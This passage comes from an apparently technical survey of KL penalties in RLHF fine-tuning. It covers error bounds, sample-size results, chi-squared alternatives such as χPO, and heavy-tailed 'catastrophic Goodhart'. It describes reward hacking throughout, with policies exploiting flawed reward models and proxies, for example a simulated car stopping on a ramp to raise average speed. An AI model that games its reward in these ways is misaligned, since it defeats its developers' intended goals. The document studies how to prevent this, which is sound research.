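Only the part in braces depends on π. A developer who maximizes the usual objective therefore also maximizes a lower bound on the intended reward, as the bandit methods do. The bound holds for every policy at once, so it remains valid however long the developer searched.

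Suppose the reference policy has a learned reward and a true reward of 0.4, and the tuned policy has a learned reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of 5 nats from the reference. With σ = 0.1 and β = 0.03, the tuned policy's true reward is at least 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.17 = 0.48, so tuning must have improved the true reward. The coefficient that gives the best guarantee is σ/√(2 · KL). A less accurate reward model therefore needs a stronger penalty, and if more comparisons reduce σ, the penalty should weaken, as it does in the bandit bounds.

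The argument is less helpful on how far a policy should move. By Mroueh's inequality, the gain in learned reward over the reference policy is at most σ_r · √(2 · KL), where σ_r is the scale of the learned reward. The limits on the gain and on the possible error therefore both grow with the square root of the KL divergence. If the gain follows its limit, as it does when learned rewards are normally distributed, and σ_r is larger than σ, the guarantee keeps improving as the policy moves away. There is a reason to stop only once the gain levels off, for example because rewards cannot exceed 1.

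Mroueh derives a turning point by also assuming that the learned reward overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence. The true gain is then bounded above by a square-root term minus a linear term, and this bound first rises and then falls.

### Errors too rare to measure

The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of σ, and σ depends on errors that the reference policy almost never triggers. Suppose a reward model is correct except on one kind of flawed response, to which it gives a reward of 1 instead of 0, and the reference policy produces such responses once in a million times. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.001. A policy that produces only these flawed responses can have a KL divergence of just ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, from the reference policy, yet its mean error is 1.

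The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition here is 0.19, which is 190 times the root-mean-square error. With this value, the inequality allows an error of 0.19 · √27.6, or 1, which is exactly the actual error. But the developers could not have known that σ was 0.19. If they tested the reward model on 10,000 responses from the reference policy, they would have a 99% chance of seeing no flawed response and concluding that the reward model was perfect.

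Whether the penalty prevents the exploit depends on β. If ordinary responses score 0.4, the optimal policy writes flawed ones 0.04% of the time with β = 0.1, 14% of the time with β = 0.05, and almost always with β = 0.02.

To be safe, one could use the largest possible σ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is always sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, but the bound on the error is then vacuous once the KL divergence reaches half a nat. Mroueh points out that many reward models produce unbounded scores, and for these no such σ is guaranteed. If the error has somewhat heavier, "sub-gamma" tails, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence. With still heavier tails, the exponential moment can be infinite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that arguments of this kind then fail.

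### How many records a penalized learner needs

The change-of-measure inequality takes the accuracy of the reward model as given. A second line of work starts from the data and asks how many records a learner needs when the objective includes a KL penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study this question for contextual bandits. In their setting, the reference policy chooses the actions in the log, and the learner observes a noisy reward for each. The learner knows a class of functions that contains the true reward function r. Success means coming within ε of the highest possible value of

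J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π||π_ref)

A learner who simply wants to maximize reward needs a number of records of order 1/ε², because estimates improve like 1/√n. Zhao and colleagues show that order 1/ε is enough for the penalized objective. The closed-form optimum π_β explains the difference. A policy π̂ that is optimal for a slightly wrong reward function falls short by

J(π_β) − J(π̂) = β · KL(π̂||π_β)

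For small errors, the right-hand side is about 1/(2β) times the variance of the error under π_β. The shortfall therefore shrinks as the square of the error, and so as 1/n. In the two-action example with β = 0.1, a reward model that overestimates B's reward by 0.157 lowers the learner's J by 0.015. With a hundred times as many records, the typical error is 0.0157, which lowers J by 0.00007.

The data must still cover the right policies. An exact version of this calculation averages the squared error over some policy between π_β and π̂, and the learner does not know which one. An earlier analysis, by Zhao and others in 2024, therefore required the data to cover every policy. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues avoid this by subtracting an uncertainty term Γ from the estimated reward before they apply the KL formula:

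π̂(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · exp{[r̂(x,a) − Γ(x,a)]/β}

Γ has the same role as in pessimistic value iteration, so with high probability all the remaining errors are underestimates, and the actions with the largest underestimates lose probability. π_β therefore has the highest average squared error of all the policies between π_β and π̂, so it is enough for the data to cover π_β. This condition is single-policy concentrability for the penalized optimum. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of records proportional to a measure of this coverage.

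In their simulated two-action bandits, the shortfall shrank at close to the predicted rate of 1/n. They also tested the method on MNIST digits with two reference policies, one uniform and one that chose a single label more than half the time. In small samples, the shortfall was noticeably larger with the second policy, but the gap between the two closed as the data grew.

These results support the view only in part. They use the same penalty as fine-tuning, and the reference policy supplies the data. But the proof relies on Γ to account for errors in the reward, with the KL penalty as an additional term. Γ can also be small for a rare action if the reward functions in the class always give it and a common action similar rewards, because records of the common action then provide information about both. The KL penalty still penalizes the rare action. However, Γ has a simple formula for tables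 and linear functions but only heuristic approximations for neural networks, so a proponent can still defend the KL penalty as the practical substitute.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem's objective already includes the penalty. In the two-action example with β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes this objective earns 0.405, although always picking B would earn 0.5. The theorem guarantees fast progress toward the policy that earns 0.405. It assumes that closeness to the reference policy is worth β per nat, so it cannot justify a penalty of that size.

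The advantage also disappears if the goal is reward alone. Suppose a learner must come within about 2ε of the reward of some policy K nats from the reference policy. The penalty on that policy, βK, can then be at most ε, so β can be at most ε/K. The required number of records grows like 1/(βε), which at β = ε/K is the slower rate, K/ε².

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the change between the two rates when there are finitely many contexts and actions. Let M be the number of contexts times the number of actions times the largest importance weight of the penalized optimum. Apart from constants and logarithms, the best achievable shortfall in the worst case is

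- M/(βn) if β is larger than about √(M/n)
- √(M/n) if β is smaller

With M = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the threshold is β = 0.1. The shortfall is of order 0.02 at β = 0.5, and of order 0.1 for any β below 0.1. A penalty weaker than the threshold does not reduce the amount of data needed. The threshold falls as 1/√n, like the best penalty in the bandit bounds, but it does not determine which β developers should choose.

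### How far the penalty lets a policy move

In all these results, a large importance weight means that the data cover the optimum poorly. The KL penalty limits these weights. The penalized optimum has importance weight exp(r/β)/Z. For rewards between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1 because it is an average of numbers that are at least 1. No weight can therefore exceed exp(1/β), as Zhao and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both note.

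| β | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million |

Actual weights can come close to this limit. Suppose β is 0.05, one response has a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. If the reference policy produces that response once in a billion samples, the optimal policy produces it about a third of the time, with a weight of more than 300 million. If the reward of 1 is a mistake, no realistic data set drawn from the reference policy would reveal it.

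Ji and colleagues also list a method by Wu and others (2025) that learns from preferences without an uncertainty term. The number of records it needs is proportional to exp(1/β), the same factor as in the table. This factor is small if β is at least half the range of the reward, and the KL penalty can then serve the purpose that the view gives it, but if β is a twentieth of the range, the guarantee requires an impractical amount of data.

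The usual penalty is sometimes called reverse KL. Some fine-tuning methods use forward KL, KL(π_ref||π), which mainly penalizes a policy for abandoning responses that the reference policy writes. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, give the first guarantees of order 1/ε for this penalty. They again subtract an uncertainty term from the reward. The optimum now has the form

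π(a|x) = β · π_ref(a|x)/[c(x) − r(x,a)]

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The weights no longer have a limit that depends only on β. In the once-in-a-billion example, the optimal policy writes the rare response 95% of the time. The sample-size guarantee can therefore hold for a penalty that does little to keep a policy away from rare responses.

The next table shows how the required number of records depends on ε and β, leaving out factors for the complexity of the reward function and for coverage. The first row is the earliest of these results, a guarantee that Xiong and others proved in 2024.

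| Work | Penalty | Policies the data must cover | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and others (2024) | Reverse KL | Optimal policy | 1/ε² |
| Zhao and others (2024) | Reverse KL | All policies | 1/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Reverse KL | Optimal policy | 1/(βε) |
| Wu and others (2025) | Reverse KL | No separate condition | exp(1/β)/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues (2026) | Forward KL | Optimal policy | 1/(βε) |

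For chi-squared and other strongly convex penalties, the 2025 paper needs neither an uncertainty term nor a coverage condition.

### A PAC-Bayes bound for fine-tuning

None of these sample-size results uses PAC-Bayes theory, but Tang and colleagues apply it to the whole fine-tuning procedure. A developer evaluates a tuned policy on n prompts with k responses each by computing the average learned reward r̂ minus an estimate of the KL penalty. The estimate comes from the log-ratios ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] of the sampled responses. Developers often limit these log-ratios to the range from −L to L because a few extreme values can destabilize training. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between this score and the policy's true penalized reward, which uses the true reward r* and the exact KL divergence.

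They split this difference into three parts. The sampling error comes from the limited number of prompts and responses. The reward-shift error comes from the reward model's mistakes on the responses that the tuned policy writes. The clipping error comes from limiting the log-ratios. For any prior P over policy parameters that does not depend on the evaluation data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is for every posterior Q at most

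(1 + 2βL) · {√[D/(2n)] + √[D/(2nk)]} + A · ē₂ + β · T

with

- D = KL(Q||P) + ln(8/δ)
- A = the square root of the second moment of the weights, relative to the reward model's training data and averaged over Q
- ē₂ = the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution
- T = the average amount by which log-ratios exceed the limit

The PAC-Bayes term, KL(Q||P), appears only in the sampling error. It is a parameter KL, and it accounts for choosing the policy using the same prompts and responses that evaluate it. Suppose n is 10,000, k is 4, β is 0.05, L is 10 and δ is 0.05. If a developer picks the best of 20 saved versions of the model, the term is ln 20, or about 3 nats, and the sampling error is at most 0.06. If the term is 100 nats, the error is at most 0.22. More prompts reduce this error, which would exist even if the reward model were perfect.

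The view is concerned with the reward-shift error. To isolate it, Tang and colleagues compare the policy's penalized reward under r̂ with its penalized reward under r*. Both contain the same KL penalty, so it cancels, and the mean error of the reward model under the new policy remains. Writing this as a weighted average over the training distribution and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

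|E_π[e]| = |E_train[w · e]| ≤ √E_train[w²] · √E_train[e²]

The first factor, the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the tuned policy has moved from the reward model's data. The output KL does not appear.

This result confirms the view's central claim that leaving the training distribution can amplify the reward model's errors. It assumes nothing about the tails of the error beyond a finite mean square. But the limit can be much looser than the one based on KL. Since the second moment of the weights is at least exp(KL), the first factor is at least 12 at a divergence of 5 nats. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 then gives a limit of at least 1.2, which is vacuous, while the sub-Gaussian inequality with σ = 0.1 gives 0.32. For the flaw that occurs once in a million responses, the two factors are 1,000 and 0.001, so this limit also equals 1.

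Tang and colleagues show that A is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in policy and one for the difference between the prompts used to train the reward model and those in deployment. The KL penalty can affect only the first factor. If people ask the deployed model about subjects that the comparisons didn't cover, the reward model can be wrong even about responses that the reference policy would write.

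The bound also takes the reward model's error on its training distribution as an input. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot compute this error, because pairwise judgments do not reveal r*. The analysis does not derive how fast the error falls as judges make more comparisons, even though, on this view, limited data are the reason to distrust the reward model. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), a concurrent paper, does not resolve this problem, because it assumes a linear reward and departs from the usual procedure of first learning a reward model from preferences.

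Raising β directly loosens the bound, because β multiplies both the range of the log-ratios and the clipping error. It helps only indirectly, by reducing A. If the reference policy wrote the training responses and the prompts are the same, the second moment of the penalized optimum's weights is at most exp(1/β), so A is at most exp(1/(2β)). This limit is about 2.7 for β = 0.5 and 22,000 for β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, it guarantees a reward-shift error below 0.1 only if the reward model's root-mean-square error is below 0.000005.

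## The view that KL is the wrong distance

In Tang and colleagues' bound, the reward-shift error depends on the second moment of the importance weights, and the output KL does not appear. Some researchers conclude that fine-tuning should keep a policy close to the reference policy but measure closeness differently, because a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can still have enormous importance weights.

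### A small divergence with enormous weights

Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and the tuned policy writes it 1% of the time. All other responses keep their old proportions, so each becomes 1% less likely. The KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻¹⁰) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 = 0.184 − 0.010 = 0.174 nats

The second moment of the weights is

0.01²/10⁻¹⁰ + 0.99² ≈ 1,000,000

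By the rule of thumb for logged trajectories, a million responses from the reference policy are then worth about one from the tuned policy. The rare response has a weight of 10⁸. KL averages the logarithms of the weights over the tuned policy's responses, while the second moment averages the weights, so this response counts as 18.4 in KL and 100 million in the second moment.

The chi-squared divergence, which is the second moment minus one, can replace KL in the fine-tuning objective. If the penalty is β times half the chi-squared divergence (the half simplifies the algebra), the optimal policy has the weights

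w(x,y) = max{0, 1 + [r̂(x,y) − c(x)]/β}

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For rewards between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.05, this limit is 21, compared with about 490 million under the KL penalty.

Suppose the reward model gives the rare response a reward of 1 and every other response 0.4. With β = 0.03, the optimal policy produces the rare response 4.6% of the time under the KL penalty and about twice in a billion responses under the chi-squared penalty.

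### An example in which the KL penalty fails

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct a problem in which a KL penalty works badly whatever its coefficient. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalized objective and solves it for the reward:

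r̂(x,y) = β ln w(x,y) + β ln Z(x), where w = π/π_ref

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two of them. DPO puts β ln w in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible:

maximize Σ ln s(β ln w(y₊) − β ln w(y₋)), where s(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

Here y₊ is the response that the judge preferred and y₋ is the other one.

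The example has one prompt and four possible responses. The reference policy generates the responses for n comparisons, and the learner knows that one of two reward functions is correct.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

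When n is large, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may settle on the wrong one. No method can identify the good rare response from such data, but a cautious learner could still choose the safe response and earn 0.5.

The next table shows the results for n = 1,000 if the learner picks the wrong reward function. The shortfall is 0.5 minus the policy's true reward. The last two columns add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, as Huang and colleagues propose.

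| β | Bad response, KL | Shortfall, KL | Bad response, KL + chi-squared | Shortfall, KL + chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.99% | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.13 | 0.1% | 0.19 |

The KL-penalized policy follows the wrong reward function when β is small. When β is large, it stays too close to the reference policy, which writes worthless filler about half the time. At the best β, the shortfall is about 0.03 with KL alone and 0.003 with the combined penalty. The chi-squared term does harm once β reaches 0.2, because the combined penalty is then too strong.

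Huang and colleagues prove that the KL shortfall does not shrink with n if β is at most 1/(2 ln n). To rule out larger values, they add a second prompt, which makes the KL shortfall at least of order 1/ln n for every β. The combined penalty can achieve order 1/√n in the same setting. Increasing n from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/ln n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

Other researchers have proposed adding a term to DPO that rewards imitating the reference policy's responses. This does not help here because the term has the same value for both reward functions, so it cannot break the tie between them. The method's guarantees also assume a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy.

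The example also reproduces a puzzling behaviour of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. With β = 0.05, the probability of the safe response drops from 50% to 4%, even though it wins most of its comparisons. The lost probability goes to a response that no judge has seen.

The failure requires bad luck both in the data and in the choice between the reward functions. It also requires a learner restricted to reward functions that give one of the two unseen responses the highest reward. A neural network that extrapolates confidently to unfamiliar responses could make a similar mistake.

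### Chi-squared preference optimization

To turn the combined penalty into a training method, Huang and colleagues replace ln w in the DPO objective with w + ln w:

maximize Σ ln s(β[w(y₊) + ln w(y₊)] − β[w(y₋) + ln w(y₋)])

They also clip the difference inside s so that it stays within twice the largest possible reward. They call the method χPO.

The new expression comes from the penalty's derivative. For a penalty of β times the average of f(w) under the reference policy, the optimal policy satisfies

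r̂(x,y) = β f′(w) + a constant for each prompt

KL corresponds to f(w) = w ln w, with derivative ln w + 1. Half the chi-squared divergence corresponds to f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, with derivative w − 1. The derivatives sum to w + ln w.

The KL term remains because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can give low-reward responses a probability of exactly zero. The equation above fails at zero, so the weights no longer determine the rewards. The KL term keeps every probability positive because the slope of w ln w falls without limit as w approaches zero. Huang and colleagues show that multiplying the KL term by any positive factor up to 1 leaves the guarantee unchanged, so the protection against errors does not come from the KL term.

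To state the guarantee, let C(π) be the second moment of policy π's weights. Let ε² be the mean squared error in the estimated reward difference between two responses from the reference policy, which shrinks like 1/n. With high probability, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π*,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ constant · [ε√C(π*) + β C(π*) + ε²/β]

With β = ε/√C(π*), all three terms are of order √(C(π*)/n). Single-policy concentrability is therefore enough.

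The proof shows that π̂ maximizes the penalized objective for the reward β(w + ln w) implied by its own weights w, so it scores at least as high as π* on that objective. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the implied reward under a policy π, measured relative to the reference policy, is at most about ε√C(π). For π*, this error and the penalty give the first two terms of the bound.

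The chi-squared penalty offsets the error for π̂. As C(π̂) grows, the possible error grows like ε√C(π̂), but the penalty grows like βC(π̂)/2. The error can therefore exceed the penalty by at most ε²/(2β), which happens when √C(π̂) = ε/β, however far the learned policy has moved.

A KL penalty cannot do the same. With ε = 0.01, the error in the 1% example can be as large as 0.01 · 1,000 = 10. The KL penalty on that policy is 0.17β, while a penalty based on half the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000β.

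The best β depends on C(π*), which the learner does not know. Setting β proportional to ε works for all policies at once but weakens the guarantee from order ε√C(π*) to order εC(π*). The guarantee also requires the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

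They tested χPO by training a model with one billion parameters to summarize online posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to those in the data set, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
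| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training. But the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so the results for β = 0.005 mainly show that DPO needs a larger coefficient. At their best settings, the two methods differ by 0.7 percentage points, less than the standard error. Huang and colleagues also tuned two extra parameters for χPO. In five of the six settings, the tuned version used the fourth root of w in place of w, which corresponds to a divergence between KL and chi-squared in strength.

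### A fast rate without a coverage condition

Zhao, Ji and others' 2025 paper gives a further argument for chi-squared. Their theorem covers penalties based on a strongly convex f, one whose second derivative is at least some positive number α. The second derivative is 1 everywhere for half the chi-squared divergence, but for KL it is 1/w, which approaches zero as the weight w grows.

For strongly convex penalties, Zhao and colleagues analyse a learner that fits the reward by least squares and maximizes the penalized estimate. To come within ε of the highest penalized value, the learner needs on the order of 1/(αβε) records, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the reward functions. It does not subtract an uncertainty term, and the data need not cover the optimal policy. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Their guarantee for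 KL has the same rate in ε but requires both an uncertainty term and coverage of the optimal policy.

The formula for the chi-squared optimum shows why the rate does not depend on coverage. An error of 0.1 in the estimated reward of a rare action changes its weight by about 0.1/β, no matter how rare the action is. The shortfall is therefore at most about 1/(2β) times the mean squared error under the reference policy. Least squares on the reference policy's data keeps that error small. Under a KL penalty, the same error of 0.1 multiplies the action's weight by up to exp(0.1/β), and the shortfall depends on the error under a policy that may take the rare action often.

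Zhao and colleagues compared the KL and chi-squared penalties on simulated linear bandits with three reference policies. The reference policies with poorer coverage had consistently larger shortfalls under KL, but the shortfalls were nearly equal under chi-squared once the samples were large.

However, this theorem also measures success by the penalized objective. In the earlier two-action example with β = 0.1, the chi-squared optimum picks B 4% of the time and earns 0.404. β must be 0.002 or less for it to always pick B, which earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say the theorem needs no coverage condition because the penalty keeps both the optimal and the learned policy close to the reference.

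If the goal is reward alone, the fast rate disappears, as it does for KL, and coverage matters again. To keep the penalty below ε for a policy with second moment C, β must be at most 2ε/(C − 1), and the required number of records then grows like C/ε². The guarantee for χPO depends on C and ε in the same way.

### Proxies that fail away from the reference policy

The guarantees so far concern a reward estimated from limited data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) arrives at the chi-squared divergence without assuming where the error comes from. It considers any proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. In one example, the proxy for short commutes is the average speed of traffic. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but a self-driving car can raise the average speed by stopping forever on an entry ramp, because highway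 traffic then flows freely while the cars behind it never arrive. The paper calls it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

Let ρ be the correlation under the reference policy. Let G_proxy and G_true be the new policy's gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. They prove that

G_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [G_proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²]

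where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. In these units, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average remainder by at most √χ².

With a correlation of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true reward must have improved if the proxy rose by more than 0.44 standard deviations. For the policy in the 1% example, the proxy would have to rise by more than 436 standard deviations for the same guarantee. The theorem does not show that a policy with a positive guaranteed gain exists.

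For decisions made in sequence, the divergence in the theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, while the penalty in RLHF compares only the action probabilities. The difference matters in one of the test environments, a simulator in which the policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. A policy that always gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot provide a comparable guarantee in general. The two kinds of divergence are equal for a language model that writes one response to each prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

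Besides traffic and insulin, they simulated a pandemic, in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy ignores their political cost. They also simulated a small grid world, in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. They estimated the divergence between the states the two policies visit by training a second network to tell the policies' behaviour apart. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

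| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

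Penalizing visited states made more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. For insulin, penalizing visited states turned a policy slightly worse than the reference into a much better one under either divergence. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the tomato world. In a variant that penalized states without actions, KL had the higher median for traffic and the pandemic. The table reports each penalty at the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which developers cannot observe in practice.

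The fifth test fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a weak 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. GPT-4o-mini then compared the tuned model's responses with the reference model's. The median win rate over five seeds was 52.8% with chi-squared (range 52.0 to 54.0) and 51.5% with KL (range 11.9 to 53.8).

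The medians are close, and the main difference is that one KL run collapsed. Roughly tripling the KL coefficient made the results much steadier but lowered the median true reward from 16.8 to 16.5, compared with 16.4 for the reference model and 16.9 for chi-squared. Chi-squared was also easier to tune. It improved on the reference model at five of the nine coefficients tested, which spanned a factor of 100, while KL improved on it at only two. These models, like the one in the χPO experiment, are far smaller than current commercial ones.

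### The difficulty of estimating chi-squared

Defenders of KL reply that it is much easier to estimate. A developer can sample responses from the tuned policy and average ln w, whereas chi-squared requires the average of w, which a few responses can dominate.

The problem is severe for long responses, as it is for long trajectories. In the earlier log-normal example with a KL divergence of 5 nats, the second moment is about 22,000, but a typical response from the tuned policy has a weight of 148. Half of the second moment comes from the 0.08% of responses with the largest weights. Estimating the second moment with a standard error of 10% takes about 2.2 million responses, compared with about 40 for KL.

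Two of the groups that tested chi-squared limited extreme weights to keep training stable. Laidlaw and colleagues report that training on the simulated environments crashed without clipping. When estimating the divergence, they also discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Doing that in the example above would remove about 80% of the second moment. χPO computes weights only for recorded responses, so it needs no samples from the tuned policy, but Huang and colleagues still found that large weights could make training unstable.

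The penalty can still serve its purpose when the weights are limited. For reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues analyse a penalty that replaces w with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which cannot exceed 1/η. For rewards between 0 and 1, their guarantee allows η = β/8. The penalty for a single response can then reach 8, so at the cap it outweighs any reward gained from an exploit. The guarantee assumes that the developer can optimize this objective accurately, which is harder when a few responses dominate the penalty.

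### How much harm the weights can do

A second defence of KL is that the second moment can greatly exaggerate the danger. The policy in the 1% example writes the rare response only 1% of the time, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this response can change the policy's average reward by at most 0.01, even though the second moment is a million. When β exceeds 0.057, the KL penalty on this policy is larger than any reward it could gain from the response. The change-of-measure bound, which uses KL but not the second moment, extends this argument to all errors with sufficiently light tails.

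The second moment can rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that picks the highest-scoring of 400 reference responses has a KL divergence of 5 nats and a second moment of 200, so it looks far safer than the 1% policy by chi-squared and far more dangerous by KL. If one reference response in 400 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score, the best-of-400 policy writes such a response 63% of the time. The 1% policy does so about 0.25% of the time, apart from its one rare response.

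But the KL penalty can be unsafe at some coefficients even when rewards are bounded. In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, the rewards also lie between 0 and 1, yet with β = 0.05 the KL-penalized policy still produced the bad response 96% of the time. The light-tail condition holds in this example only for a scale σ of at least 0.26. As with the earlier once-in-a-million flaw, the developer's data do not contain the responses that determine this scale.

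## The view that the error is not a sampling error

Neither more data nor a better divergence can correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants satisfied readers, but its log records only clicks. A new policy favours sensational headlines. 60% of readers click on them, but only 30% are glad they did. With 100,000 records, the Catoni-type bound in the earlier example guarantees a click rate of at least 0.55. With 10 million, the guarantee rises to almost 0.6. Both guarantees are correct, but they apply only to clicks, so the extra data does not reveal how few readers are satisfied.

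To separate the two kinds of error, let r∞ be the reward function that a learner would arrive at with unlimited data of the same kind. The reward model's error is then

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r∞) + (r∞ − r*)

The first part is sampling error and the second is misspecification. The bandit bounds assume that the recorded reward is the reward that matters. Under that assumption the second part is zero, so the bounds have no term for it.

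The two parts also call for different penalties. In the bandit bounds, the best penalty falls like 1/√n, so with enough data the learned policy can be arbitrarily far from the logging policy. If the reward is misspecified, the learner then ends up maximizing r∞ even where it differs from r*. On this view, the bounds therefore give the wrong reason for the penalty in fine-tuning and the wrong rule for setting its size.

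Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance between their problem and offline reinforcement learning superficial because offline learners lack coverage, whereas in their own problem the reward is wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL regularization as a "last-resort hedge". KL regularization limits the damage a flawed reward can do, but the policy still maximizes that reward over a smaller region.

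### Heavy-tailed errors

The change-of-measure inequality applies to error from any source, as long as the exponential moment is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where that moment is infinite. The paper defines the learned reward as an unbounded score U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. Suppose the learned rewards of the reference policy's responses have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

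The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, and let q(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, for some constant c, by scaling up all responses above t by the same factor and scaling down the rest. Responses above t score more than t on average, so they add at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is approximately

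(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/q(t)]

With a heavy tail, ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

The table shows the divergence for c = 5 and three error distributions. In the power-law case, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The policy raises the mean error by about 7.5 in that case and by 5 in the other two.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, power law | KL, exponential tail | KL, normal tail |
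|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.072 | 5.0 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.0095 | 5.0 | 25,000 |

In the second row, a policy that changes one response in 200 gains 7.5 points of learned reward with a KL divergence of only 0.072 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.007. A larger β does not help, because the policy can always raise c and t further, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

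Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V has light tails, its mean approaches its mean under the reference policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. The learned reward can thus be arbitrarily high while the true value is no better than before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow during training, so the true value could still rise. A bounded reward also rules out the construction, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, so it would have no incentive to avoid the larger ones.

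### When light tails are enough

With light-tailed errors, optimization can work well. Kwa and colleagues show that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero.

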